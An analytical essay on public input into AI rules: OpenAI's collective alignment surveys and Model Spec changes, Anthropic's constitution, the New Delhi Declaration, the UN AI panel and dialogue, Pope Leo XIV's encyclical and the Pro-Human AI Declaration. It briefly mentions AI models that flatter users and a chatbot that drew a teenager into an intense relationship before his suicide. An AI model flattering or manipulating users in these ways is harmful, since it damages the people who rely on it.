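| International group, on priorities | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Taiwan, on rights and local differences | 75 | 43 | 2 |
| Young people, on regional and cultural variation | 51 | 2 | 0 |

Participants often agreed on broad priorities but much less often on the narrower question. Different people took part in each round, so the question may not explain the whole difference. Still, Devine and colleagues concluded, plausibly, that consensus on AI may break down when people face a more specific decision.

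Participants voted 195 to 74 against the statement that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights. But they voted 144 to 106 for the statement that its answers in very religious countries should reflect local traditions. Together, these positions resemble UNESCO's pluralism, which allows for tradition but gives human rights precedence. An engineer could not tell from them what the model should do when a user asks whether a daughter may refuse a marriage her parents have arranged and local tradition does not allow her to refuse.

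The team recruited international volunteers through newsletters, social media and professional contacts. About half lived in the UK, and about half worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues defended this by pointing out that vTaiwan tries to include every relevant perspective rather than a statistical sample. That defence works better for a debate about Uber in Taiwan, where an organiser can list the affected groups, than for a chatbot with users everywhere.

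The team also recognised a more serious departure from the Taiwanese model, in which the process usually leads to a decision by parliament. The pilot led to a report for OpenAI, which had no duty to act on it. Devine and colleagues urged that future processes be tied to outcomes that matter to the participants.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes the first version of the Spec, from May 2024, as continuing the company's research on "collective alignment", meaning public input to model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), pilot studies with about 1,000 people influenced some changes in the February 2025 version.

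OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a further survey. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the US, and all had to be able to read English. They read requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to comment on the Spec itself. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time.

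Some of this agreement may come from what the ranking model had learned about people rather than from the text of the Spec. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, and admitted that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI also chose the requests, and a different selection could have produced a different percentage.

Where participants and the Spec disagreed, OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model separately proposed changes, which then went through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main results:

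| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted, as a clarification that the Spec allows it on any political topic |
| More political content tailored to particular groups or people | Refused, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until after more research and product work |

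The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing principle, while the two it refused or deferred would each have loosened a restriction. OpenAI had a good reason for refusing to allow tailored political content. Someone who ranks answers one at a time can't see the effect of sending out ten million persuasive letters, each written to exploit its reader's worries. But the participants never had a chance to consider this reason and change their minds, and OpenAI did not consult them on its final proposals.

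*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) further analyzes what these participants wanted. For each request, they rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. The full dataset keeps about 15 criteria per request, including ones that contradict each other. A shorter version usually keeps four that are highly rated and compatible. In one request, a user asked about the economic advantages in rural Senegal of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women. Some participants wanted the answer to include the Islamic context, and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version leaves out the Islamic context and keeps a criterion about gender equality.

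Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. It relies on average ratings, which would have favoured statement X in the Polis example. The criteria also predict the group's preferences better than those of individual members, so a model that satisfies the public as a whole can still disappoint many people. Scores based on the criteria matched the group's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons, but they matched a typical individual's choice in only a little over 60 percent, where guessing would give 50.

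### How much public input remains in the current rules

The public has contributed little to Anthropic's rules. In March 2024 the company added one of the experiment's 75 principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long prose document that explains how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic's staff wrote this constitution with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and do not appear to have put it to a public vote or survey.

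OpenAI regularly considers public feedback on the Spec, but treats it as advisory. In a March 2026 account, OpenAI lists public comments among the usual reasons for changing the Spec, alongside internal findings, new policies and new products. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. People who are neither developers nor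 users have no say, even if an employer uses the model to read their job applications. The value of care gives them some protection, because under it the model is meant to consider those its work affects.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. If he is right, most of what earlier participants contributed has probably survived. The five values, however, do not seem to have come from those participants.

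### Can a company gain legitimacy by asking?

Rule-makers are legitimate if they have a right to make the rules, which gives people a reason to accept even rules they dislike. Critics doubt that a company can gain legitimacy by consulting the public, because the company chooses the question, the participants and the method, and may ignore the answer. If it follows only the advice it likes, the consultation gives it good publicity without adding to its right to make the rules.

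Considerable evidence supports the critics. Anthropic told its participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but the model they shaped was for research. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that proposals were less likely to succeed if they concerned rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the hard rules, which users cannot change themselves, and the most over defaults, which they often can.

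A defender of the companies could reasonably argue that they don't need the legitimacy of public input for matters of tone, because users can switch from ChatGPT to Claude. Newspapers don't ask the public to approve their style guides either, and readers who dislike a paper's style can buy another. The argument is much weaker for a job applicant, who does not choose which model reads her application. It also weakens if the leading companies all adopt similar rules.

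Huang and colleagues appealed instead to the fairness of the procedure. They cited Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about values may still accept principles produced by a fair process, and pointed out that every participant in their experiment had an equal chance to speak and vote. This makes the participants equal to one another but not to Anthropic, which set the threshold and decided what to do with the result. In Philip Pettit's terms, a company that follows public advice only as long as it wishes is still a kind master.

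Openness is a better defence. OpenAI publishes the Spec, so outsiders can tell whether an annoying answer is a mistake or a policy. It also published its participants' answers and said which proposals it had refused, so critics can check whether it mainly refused those that would cost it money. Anthropic also released the votes and the code from its experiment. These disclosures give journalists, customers and legislators something specific to object to, though they don't force either company to change anything.

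The critics also go too far if they mean that a rule-maker must always do what the public wants. A majority might want a model that helps people spy on their partners, and a company would be right to refuse. Democracies limit majorities too, through constitutional rights and courts. But a court is supposed to be independent of the parties, and OpenAI itself judged the proposals to change its rules.

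A company could meet much of the objection by giving up some of this power. It could promise in advance to adopt any proposal above a certain level of agreement unless an independent panel found that it would endanger someone. Meta set a partial precedent in social media by committing to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless this would break the law. Without such a commitment, public input is best understood as evidence about what people want. It can improve the rules, but the right to impose them would have to come from somewhere else, such as legislation. OpenAI conceded that a process with so many automated parts might not offer enough legitimacy.

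### Should models help people to flourish?

Some researchers think all these projects are wrong to start from what people say they prefer. Another of OpenAI's ten grants went to the Meaning Alignment Institute, whose researchers tried to find the values behind people's opinions. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman described the results in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how a model should respond to hard requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and drew out what each person thought worth paying attention to. Participants then judged which values were wiser in the situation. Eighty-nine percent considered the outcome fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

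Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended this idea in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They argued that lists of preferences and loosely worded principles are too thin, because they don't distinguish lasting values from passing wishes or capture goods that people can only have together. They called for "thick" models of value, which represent what people care about with enough structure for an AI system to reason about a new case. A thick version of the Public constitution's "least scary" principle, for example, would record what the voters wanted to protect, so that a model could distinguish a threat from a ghost story. Edelman and colleagues held that designers could build such models without imposing any particular vision of flourishing.

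In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that models should aim at flourishing. Models would remain safe and also actively support health, meaning, character and close relationships, in ways that vary with the person and the culture. They compared current safety work to psychology before it began to study well-being, when psychologists could diagnose illness but had no measure of a good life. Developers can likewise train a model to avoid a long list of harms without making it good for its users. For example, a model that flatters its users may break no safety rule.

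OpenAI's account of March 2026 is more cautious. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it says its models should not pursue that goal on their own initiative, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everybody. The two positions are closer than they sound, because OpenAI also promises not to train its models to increase "non-beneficial time-on-site", and applying that phrase requires a view about which hours with a chatbot do a person good.

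Laukkonen and colleagues share the worry about who decides. They warn that a model meant to encourage flourishing can become paternalistic if its designers hide their own values in it, push users towards a narrow set of goals and call this benevolence. They argue that users and communities should choose the goals, and that many separate bodies should oversee the models instead of one. A person consents to guidance when she asks to be held to her own long-term aims, but not when the company defines those aims for her. A supporter of liberal neutrality could accept guidance she has asked for in this way, since nobody else has ranked her way of life.

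But consent does not settle every case. Suppose a student has asked a model to help her become a better writer, and late one night she tells it to just write her essay. Refusing would serve her earlier goal, while complying would respect her current choice. She could have said beforehand which should take priority, but few people will. Most users will never set a goal, and for them the company's default determines whether the model writes the essay or offers to help with the first paragraph.

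## The New Delhi Declaration and the UN Global Dialogue, 2026

A handful of companies, mostly in the US and China, write the rules for models that people use in almost every country. In 2026, governments tried twice to agree on what AI should do for their societies. At a summit in New Delhi in February, they endorsed a short declaration. In Geneva in July, the United Nations held the first meeting of the Global Dialogue, a forum open to all member states, where a new scientific panel presented its first report.

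### Welfare for all, in seven pillars

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February, after similar summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact came out late on the last day, and Fortune (2026) reported that both the US and China had endorsed it.

Published counts of the endorsers differ. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) puts the first count at 88 (86 countries and two international organisations). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had since joined. The final count is therefore 91 (89 countries and two organisations). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU, apparently leaving out the International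 Fund for Agricultural Development, which CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* lists as an endorser.

The New Delhi Declaration is guided by a Sanskrit phrase, which it translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Taken literally, this is a demanding criterion because it seems to rule out the utilitarian trade-off in which gains for many people outweigh the ruin of a few. The declaration does not specify how much each person should gain, who should provide these gains or how to measure them.

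Under this principle, the declaration has seven pillars, which the drafters called Chakras. The table is based on a revised draft of 10 February (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). CADE's summary of the adopted text lists the same pillars and initiatives.

| Pillar | What the endorsers accept | Voluntary initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | All countries need affordable access to the resources for developing and using AI | A charter on spreading access |
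| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI has great potential for development | A collection of successful uses for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures by industry and suitable policies are important | A shared store of tools, tests and good practice |
| Science | Researchers in more countries should be able to use AI infrastructure | A network of scientific institutions |
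| Access for social empowerment | Cooperation can help more people use AI to get knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | People need training and an understanding of AI | Principles for reskilling and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI systems should use less energy | Guiding principles and a guide to infrastructure |

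No pillar obliges endorsers to do anything. The declaration mostly uses the verbs "recognize" and "take note of", and in UN practice "take note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. At the summit, some AI companies also promised, again voluntarily, to help produce evidence on how people use AI at work and to improve the testing of models in neglected languages.

The text is non-binding on both growth and security, but it is more emphatic about growth. The draft says that AI has "unprecedented potential" for development, while on security it says that "deepening our understanding" remains important. The words "rights", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the draft or in CADE's summary of the final version. Human rights come first among the values in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, which China and most of the Declaration's other endorsers had already accepted. Leaving them out probably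 made it easier to get so many governments to endorse one text within a week. It also means that an endorsing government could spread AI widely and use it to watch its critics without contradicting the Declaration.

### A panel that may not prescribe and a dialogue that may not decide

The UN bodies have a more formal basis. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states promised to create them. They set out the details in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution they adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Neither body may deal with military uses of AI.

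The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. UN staff are ineligible, members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Two members are American and two are Chinese. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code of practice, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

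The Panel publishes an annual report on existing research and can also publish briefs on particular themes. Its work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution gives it no power to inspect companies or demand data.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. In 2026 the co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Participants do not vote, and the closest thing to a decision will come in connection with the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the next co-chairs must consult governments to agree "common understandings"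 on the priorities for international AI governance.

### Who took part

Attendance figures for the Geneva meeting vary widely. In July the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants and over 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the figures released with the summary were more than 3,000 people, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Two other UN conferences on digital technology took place in Geneva that week, which may explain some of the difference.

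Before the meeting, governments, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). That is a wider spread than at most AI forums, although Asia and Africa have more than three-quarters of the world's people.

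*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months. One of its main findings is that few people control the technology. The US has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025. Developers also design most of the safety tests for their own models, so outsiders largely depend on their goodwill. Citing another UN body, the Panel reported that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions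 on AI governance.

It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act now may act on weak evidence, while those that wait for better evidence may intervene too late. The Panel found more than 40 kinds of governance instrument in use, from laws to corporate codes, but little evidence of whether they work. The Panel considers that human oversight, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, is not yet a measurable requirement.

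The members sometimes went beyond description and made mild recommendations. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and called a UN platform a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk. These recommendations show how hard it is to write something useful to policymakers without prescribing anything.

### What the co-chairs heard

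López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. An abstract, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access
- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential
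- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of AI's development and use
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together

Countries may agree less on human rights than they appear to. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars, compares the statements delivered in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in their statements. The article concludes that a rights-based approach divides countries, and that universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

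However, a government can leave something out of a short speech without rejecting it. Uruguay itself belongs to the Group of 77, and Japan is a democracy with strong constitutional rights. The statements are better evidence of what governments put first than of what they reject. This reading also fits their ranking of capacity above safety.

### The council that Cath and colleagues wanted

In 2017, Cath and colleagues proposed an international council on AI that would have combined functions the UN has now given to two bodies.

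| | Proposed council | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, companies, civil society and researchers | 40 experts | All governments and other interested groups |
| Control | Governments convene it, then let go | The General Assembly appoints members, who may not take instructions from governments | The General Assembly sets the format, and its president appoints the co-chairs |
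| Funding | Left open | Donations, so far from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, plus UN support | Donations and existing UN resources |
| First task | Describe the future that people want | Assess existing research | Exchange views and experience |
| Output | Advice on long-term strategy | Reports without recommendations | A summary, and in 2027 common understandings |
| Duration | Continues as the technology changes | Three-year terms | One more meeting planned |

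The General Assembly may reconsider both bodies in its session of 2027–28.

Splitting the functions prevents governments from deleting findings they dislike, though ministers can still dispute them in the Dialogue. The Panel had full discretion over its report, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Governments thus gave up some control, as Cath and colleagues had wanted, but they kept control of the Dialogue. Patients' groups and companies may speak there, but only governments will negotiate the common understandings.

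Nobody has taken on the council's first task. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe a future, and the Dialogue's co-chairs can only report what others would like. The phrase "welfare for all" comes closest to describing a good AI society, but it is little more than a slogan.

### Is access to AI a good thing in itself?

Aneja and Gupta, of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, welcomed the range of people the co-chairs had consulted. But they accused the UN of "techno-developmentalist" thinking, in which access to AI is desirable in itself and a lack of access is a deficit to overcome. They saw this in the order of the themes in Geneva, where opportunities and capacity came before safety and human rights. They argued that such thinking distracts from who profits as AI spreads and from whether AI helps development at all.

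The Panel's evidence shows that access to AI can be useless or even harmful. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Clinic staff without translation software would know that they needed an interpreter. But in India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. This has saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics was there to treat them.

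Suppose a region without such a network introduces the same software, screens 100,000 people and finds 5,000 who need treatment. Its clinics can treat only 1,000 people a year, and they already treat that many. A ministry that measures access will report 100,000 people reached, but the clinics will still treat no more than 1,000 a year, though they may choose those patients better.

The UN can reply that the Panel and the co-chairs distinguished access from capacity. The Panel counted infrastructure, talent and the ability to govern AI as parts of capacity, and warned that countries relying on foreign models may gain access but lose control over standards and safeguards. Developing countries' governments have also asked for this, so it would be patronising for people in rich countries to tell them they want the wrong thing.

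This answers part of the criticism, because capacity includes the ability to reject a system. A ministry with its own testers can find out that a translation tool is dangerous and refuse to buy it. But most of the Panel's remedies, such as computing credits and investment in data centres, would help countries acquire more AI. And a government that asks for access does not necessarily speak for the people it will use the systems on, which may be one reason most other groups ranked safety first.

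### Harms without culprits

Aneja and Gupta also complained that the Panel and the participants in the Dialogue discussed harms without clearly saying who was responsible for them. The Panel's report supports their complaint. It describes a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a chatbot drew him into an intense relationship, and treats this as "an industry-wide challenge" without naming the company. It warns that governments and businesses can use AI to monitor whole populations, but does not name a government that does so. It does name Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC when it discusses market shares.

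The Panel has reasons to be cautious about naming companies and governments. Its forty members had to reach broad agreement, courts are still considering claims against chatbot companies, and a government that was singled out might stop cooperating. Aneja and Gupta's complaint that the Dialogue largely left out warfare is better directed at the General Assembly, which excluded military AI from the start. That exclusion doesn't cover domestic surveillance, though, and a warning about surveillance puts no pressure on anyone if it names no one. The Panel could name companies and governments where a court or regulator has already established the facts, without making any recommendation.

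### Talk before rules

Aneja and Gupta's last objection is that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Researchers and campaigners had documented many of the harms long before the Geneva meeting, and they saw little use in another forum for describing them. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need deliberation from well-established harms, and to work towards mandatory disclosures and red lines for those harms. They also proposed regular regional meetings with the resources to influence the agenda, and formal ways to bring in evidence from affected communities.

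Defenders of the UN process argue that inclusion and shared evidence have to come before binding rules. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the UN's advantage is its universality and political legitimacy, but concedes that universality also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. If a few rich countries wrote binding rules now, the 118 countries outside the main discussions would have little reason to accept them. Many governments also lack the experts to judge what they would be signing. There is a precedent in climate policy, where the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and agreed on binding targets for rich countries in 1997.

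This argument is good where the evidence is still disputed, as with AI's effect on employment. It is much weaker for AI that makes sexual images of children, which the EU has already banned. The Panel cited an estimate that images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexualised deepfakes. The climate precedent is also only partly reassuring, because seven years passed between the report and the targets, and the Panel's evidence dilemma is that AI may not allow that much time.

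Child protection is therefore a fair test of the defenders' claim that dialogue is a step toward rules. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva, and the co-chairs singled out children in their summary. If governments cannot agree in 2027 on even one specific duty in this area, such as reporting incidents, that claim will be hard to defend.

### What the US endorsed and what it avoided

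The limited role of the United States is also an obvious gap in inclusion. Aneja and Gupta wrote of the "absence of the United States" from Geneva, meaning that it stayed outside or at the edge of the process. According to Tanner and colleagues, Katie Strickland, a White House adviser on science and technology, did speak there about adoption, economic growth and liberty. But *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国”* (留白, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that draws on the Christian Science Monitor, notes that no senior American official was on the UN's list of featured guests. It also reports that Linda Bonyo, the founder of a Kenyan legal organisation, said she used to hold international online meetings in the afternoon so that Americans could join, but now holds them in the morning, when it suits the Chinese.

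In February, the US had already forced a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the US and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The US endorsed the New Delhi Declaration the same month.

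These positions are consistent. The Declaration favours adoption, voluntary measures by industry and respect for national sovereignty, and it creates no body that could later seek further commitments. The UN process is also non-binding today, so the United States seems to object to the UN as a place where obligations might one day arise. In June, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had presented a rival declaration on AI's opportunities, which 34 other countries signed. The American endorsement in New Delhi is therefore evidence of support for spreading AI, not for governing it jointly.

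China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and it urged the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. But it is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the organization's founding agreement.

Without the US, common understandings reached in 2027 would lack the support of the country with most of the world's AI computing power. These understandings could still affect American companies through their customers. Aneja and Gupta suggested that the Dialogue help governments with purchasing standards. A health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy any model whose developer does not report serious incidents. One small country has little bargaining power against a large developer, but 50 countries with the same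 clause in their contracts would have much more.

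## The papal encyclical and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026

In New Delhi, 89 countries endorsed the phrase "welfare for all" without agreeing on what it requires. Two other documents from 2026 give more definite criteria for a good life with AI. In May, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, which bases its criteria on a complete moral doctrine. In March, a coalition of mostly American churches, labour unions, campaign groups and media figures had issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its signatories share no doctrine and disagree on many other questions.

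### Four principles from Catholic teaching

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) marks the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended fair wages and workers' associations. Leo XIV addresses "all men and women of goodwill" as well as Catholics, and compares two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people with one language and one plan build a tower to make a name for themselves. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah gives each family a section of the ruined wall to rebuild. Leo XIV wants people to develop AI the way Nehemiah rebuilt the wall, with the work shared among them.

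He distinguishes four senses of dignity. Moral dignity depends on how a person acts, social dignity on their living conditions and the respect others show them, and existential dignity on how they see their own worth. Every human being has ontological dignity simply by existing, because God willed, created and loves each one, and nobody can lose it. These distinctions help with the dispute over care robots, because a clumsy robot can damage an old man's social or existential dignity and a good one may restore some of it, but neither affects his ontological dignity.

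Leo follows the Second Vatican Council in defining the common good as the social conditions that allow people, in groups or individually, to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. He adds that it is more than the sum of individual benefits. For example, an AI tutor might raise every pupil's marks but leave the children studying alone, without the benefits of learning together.

Subsidiarity means that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect, and that higher authorities should support families, associations and local communities without replacing them. Earlier popes used the principle mainly to limit the state. Leo argues that in digital life, the companies that control platforms, data and computing power have replaced the state as the highest level. Subsidiarity therefore limits these companies, and it may require the state to step in.

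Solidarity means recognizing that each person's future depends on everyone else's and being firmly determined to act accordingly. The table groups Leo's main demands by the principle that most directly supports each one, although he wants readers to consider the principles together.

| Principle | Work | Concentrated power | Responsibility for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Employers treat workers as ends, not as a cost to cut | Nobody's worth depends on a score | Identifiable people answer for each decision |
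| Common good | Governments make access to work for all a priority | Governments regulate who owns data, and people manage it as a shared good | Law and independent oversight back up ethics |
| Subsidiarity | Local groups and unions help find solutions | Companies open their algorithms to checks and appeals | Communities help set standards, not just monitor them afterwards |
| Solidarity | Companies protect the hidden workers who label data or extract minerals | Decision-makers consider all peoples and future generations | Companies check their supply chains for exploitation |

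Leo goes further on work than most writers of AI principles. He considers work part of a dignified life, so income alone cannot replace it. He accepts that financial help may be necessary in an emergency, but not as the only response to unemployment, so a basic income for everyone put out of work by AI would not satisfy him. Whenever employers introduce automation, he wants them to take "verifiable measures" to protect jobs, retraining and workers' participation. But he does not say how many jobs a company may cut, and he calls the protection of employment a "general rule", which allows exceptions.

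Leo is stricter about responsibility than AI4People, whose decide-to-delegate model lets people hand over a decision for the sake of efficacy if they can take it back. He says nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to an AI system, even if doing so would be more effective. He also argues that giving AI better values is not enough if a few people choose them, because their moral vision then becomes an invisible part of everyone's surroundings. He wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks that companies build into their models.

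### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2017 Asilomar principles, organised the Declaration. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming. It places the meeting in early January, but the Future of Life Institute's page for participants, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives the dates as 26–28 January. That page lists people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, several churches and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) says that the coalition wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it after gathering in New Orleans. At least 94 percent of those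 present approved each position.

The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Institute told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate other events through their size and funding. The EU's expert group gives her some support, since industry held half the seats and the red lines disappeared. But the organisers also did not hear objections from the people who would have to comply. For example, one principle forbids AI designed to "autonomously self-improve" but does not specify whether this covers a film recommendation program that retrains itself nightly on viewers' clicks.

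The Declaration has 33 principles under five headings, which its supporters treat as pillars.

| Pillar | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches for powerful systems; no superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies or government bailouts; democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and society |
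| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploitation of children's emotional attachment; safety tests for chatbots before release |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights to correct and delete personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for defective systems; criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |

By 5 December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The individuals include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Yoshua Bengio of the UN's scientific panel and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech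 Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO itself, the main federation of American unions, did not. The number of organisations is somewhat inflated, because a list published in March has some names twice and includes many very small businesses.

Some signatories had reservations. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they can become policy. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement, in which it called work an essential element of human dignity, rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and listed eight policies, starting with stronger collective bargaining rights.

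The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's addition points to a gap in the declaration it signed, and its position on replacing workers with AI is closer to the pope's. The declaration's preamble warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs, yet none of the 33 principles would stop an employer from replacing staff with AI. One principle calls for sharing prosperity broadly, but a government could do that by paying the unemployed.

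### What 80 percent of voters chose

On 19 and 20 February, between the meeting and the launch, the Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. The results appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). On each of six subjects, respondents chose between a statement in the spirit of the Declaration and an opposing one, or answered "not sure".

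| Subject | Declaration's side | Opposing side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Relationships and children | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Freedom and personal data | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Overall approach | 80% | 10% | 10% |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 89 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 percent of Donald Trump's preferred the Declaration's overall approach.

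But each statement combines several claims. On relationships, one statement was that AI should not replace family, friends, faith and community, children deserve extra protection, companies should test chatbots for known risks, and AI should never pretend to be human. The other was that AI may become a tutor, coach or companion if users want it, clear labels are fine, and strict limits on "attachment" would block useful tools. A voter who wants to protect children but leave adults alone would agree with parts of both.

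Suppose that of 100 voters, 40 want limits on AI companions for everyone, 35 want them only for children, and 25 want none. If the middle group chooses the protective statement, it wins by 75 to 25, although 60 voters oppose limits for adults. The Declaration's website presents the real result, 73 percent, as the share who "want children protected from manipulative AI", although that was only one of the claims they accepted.

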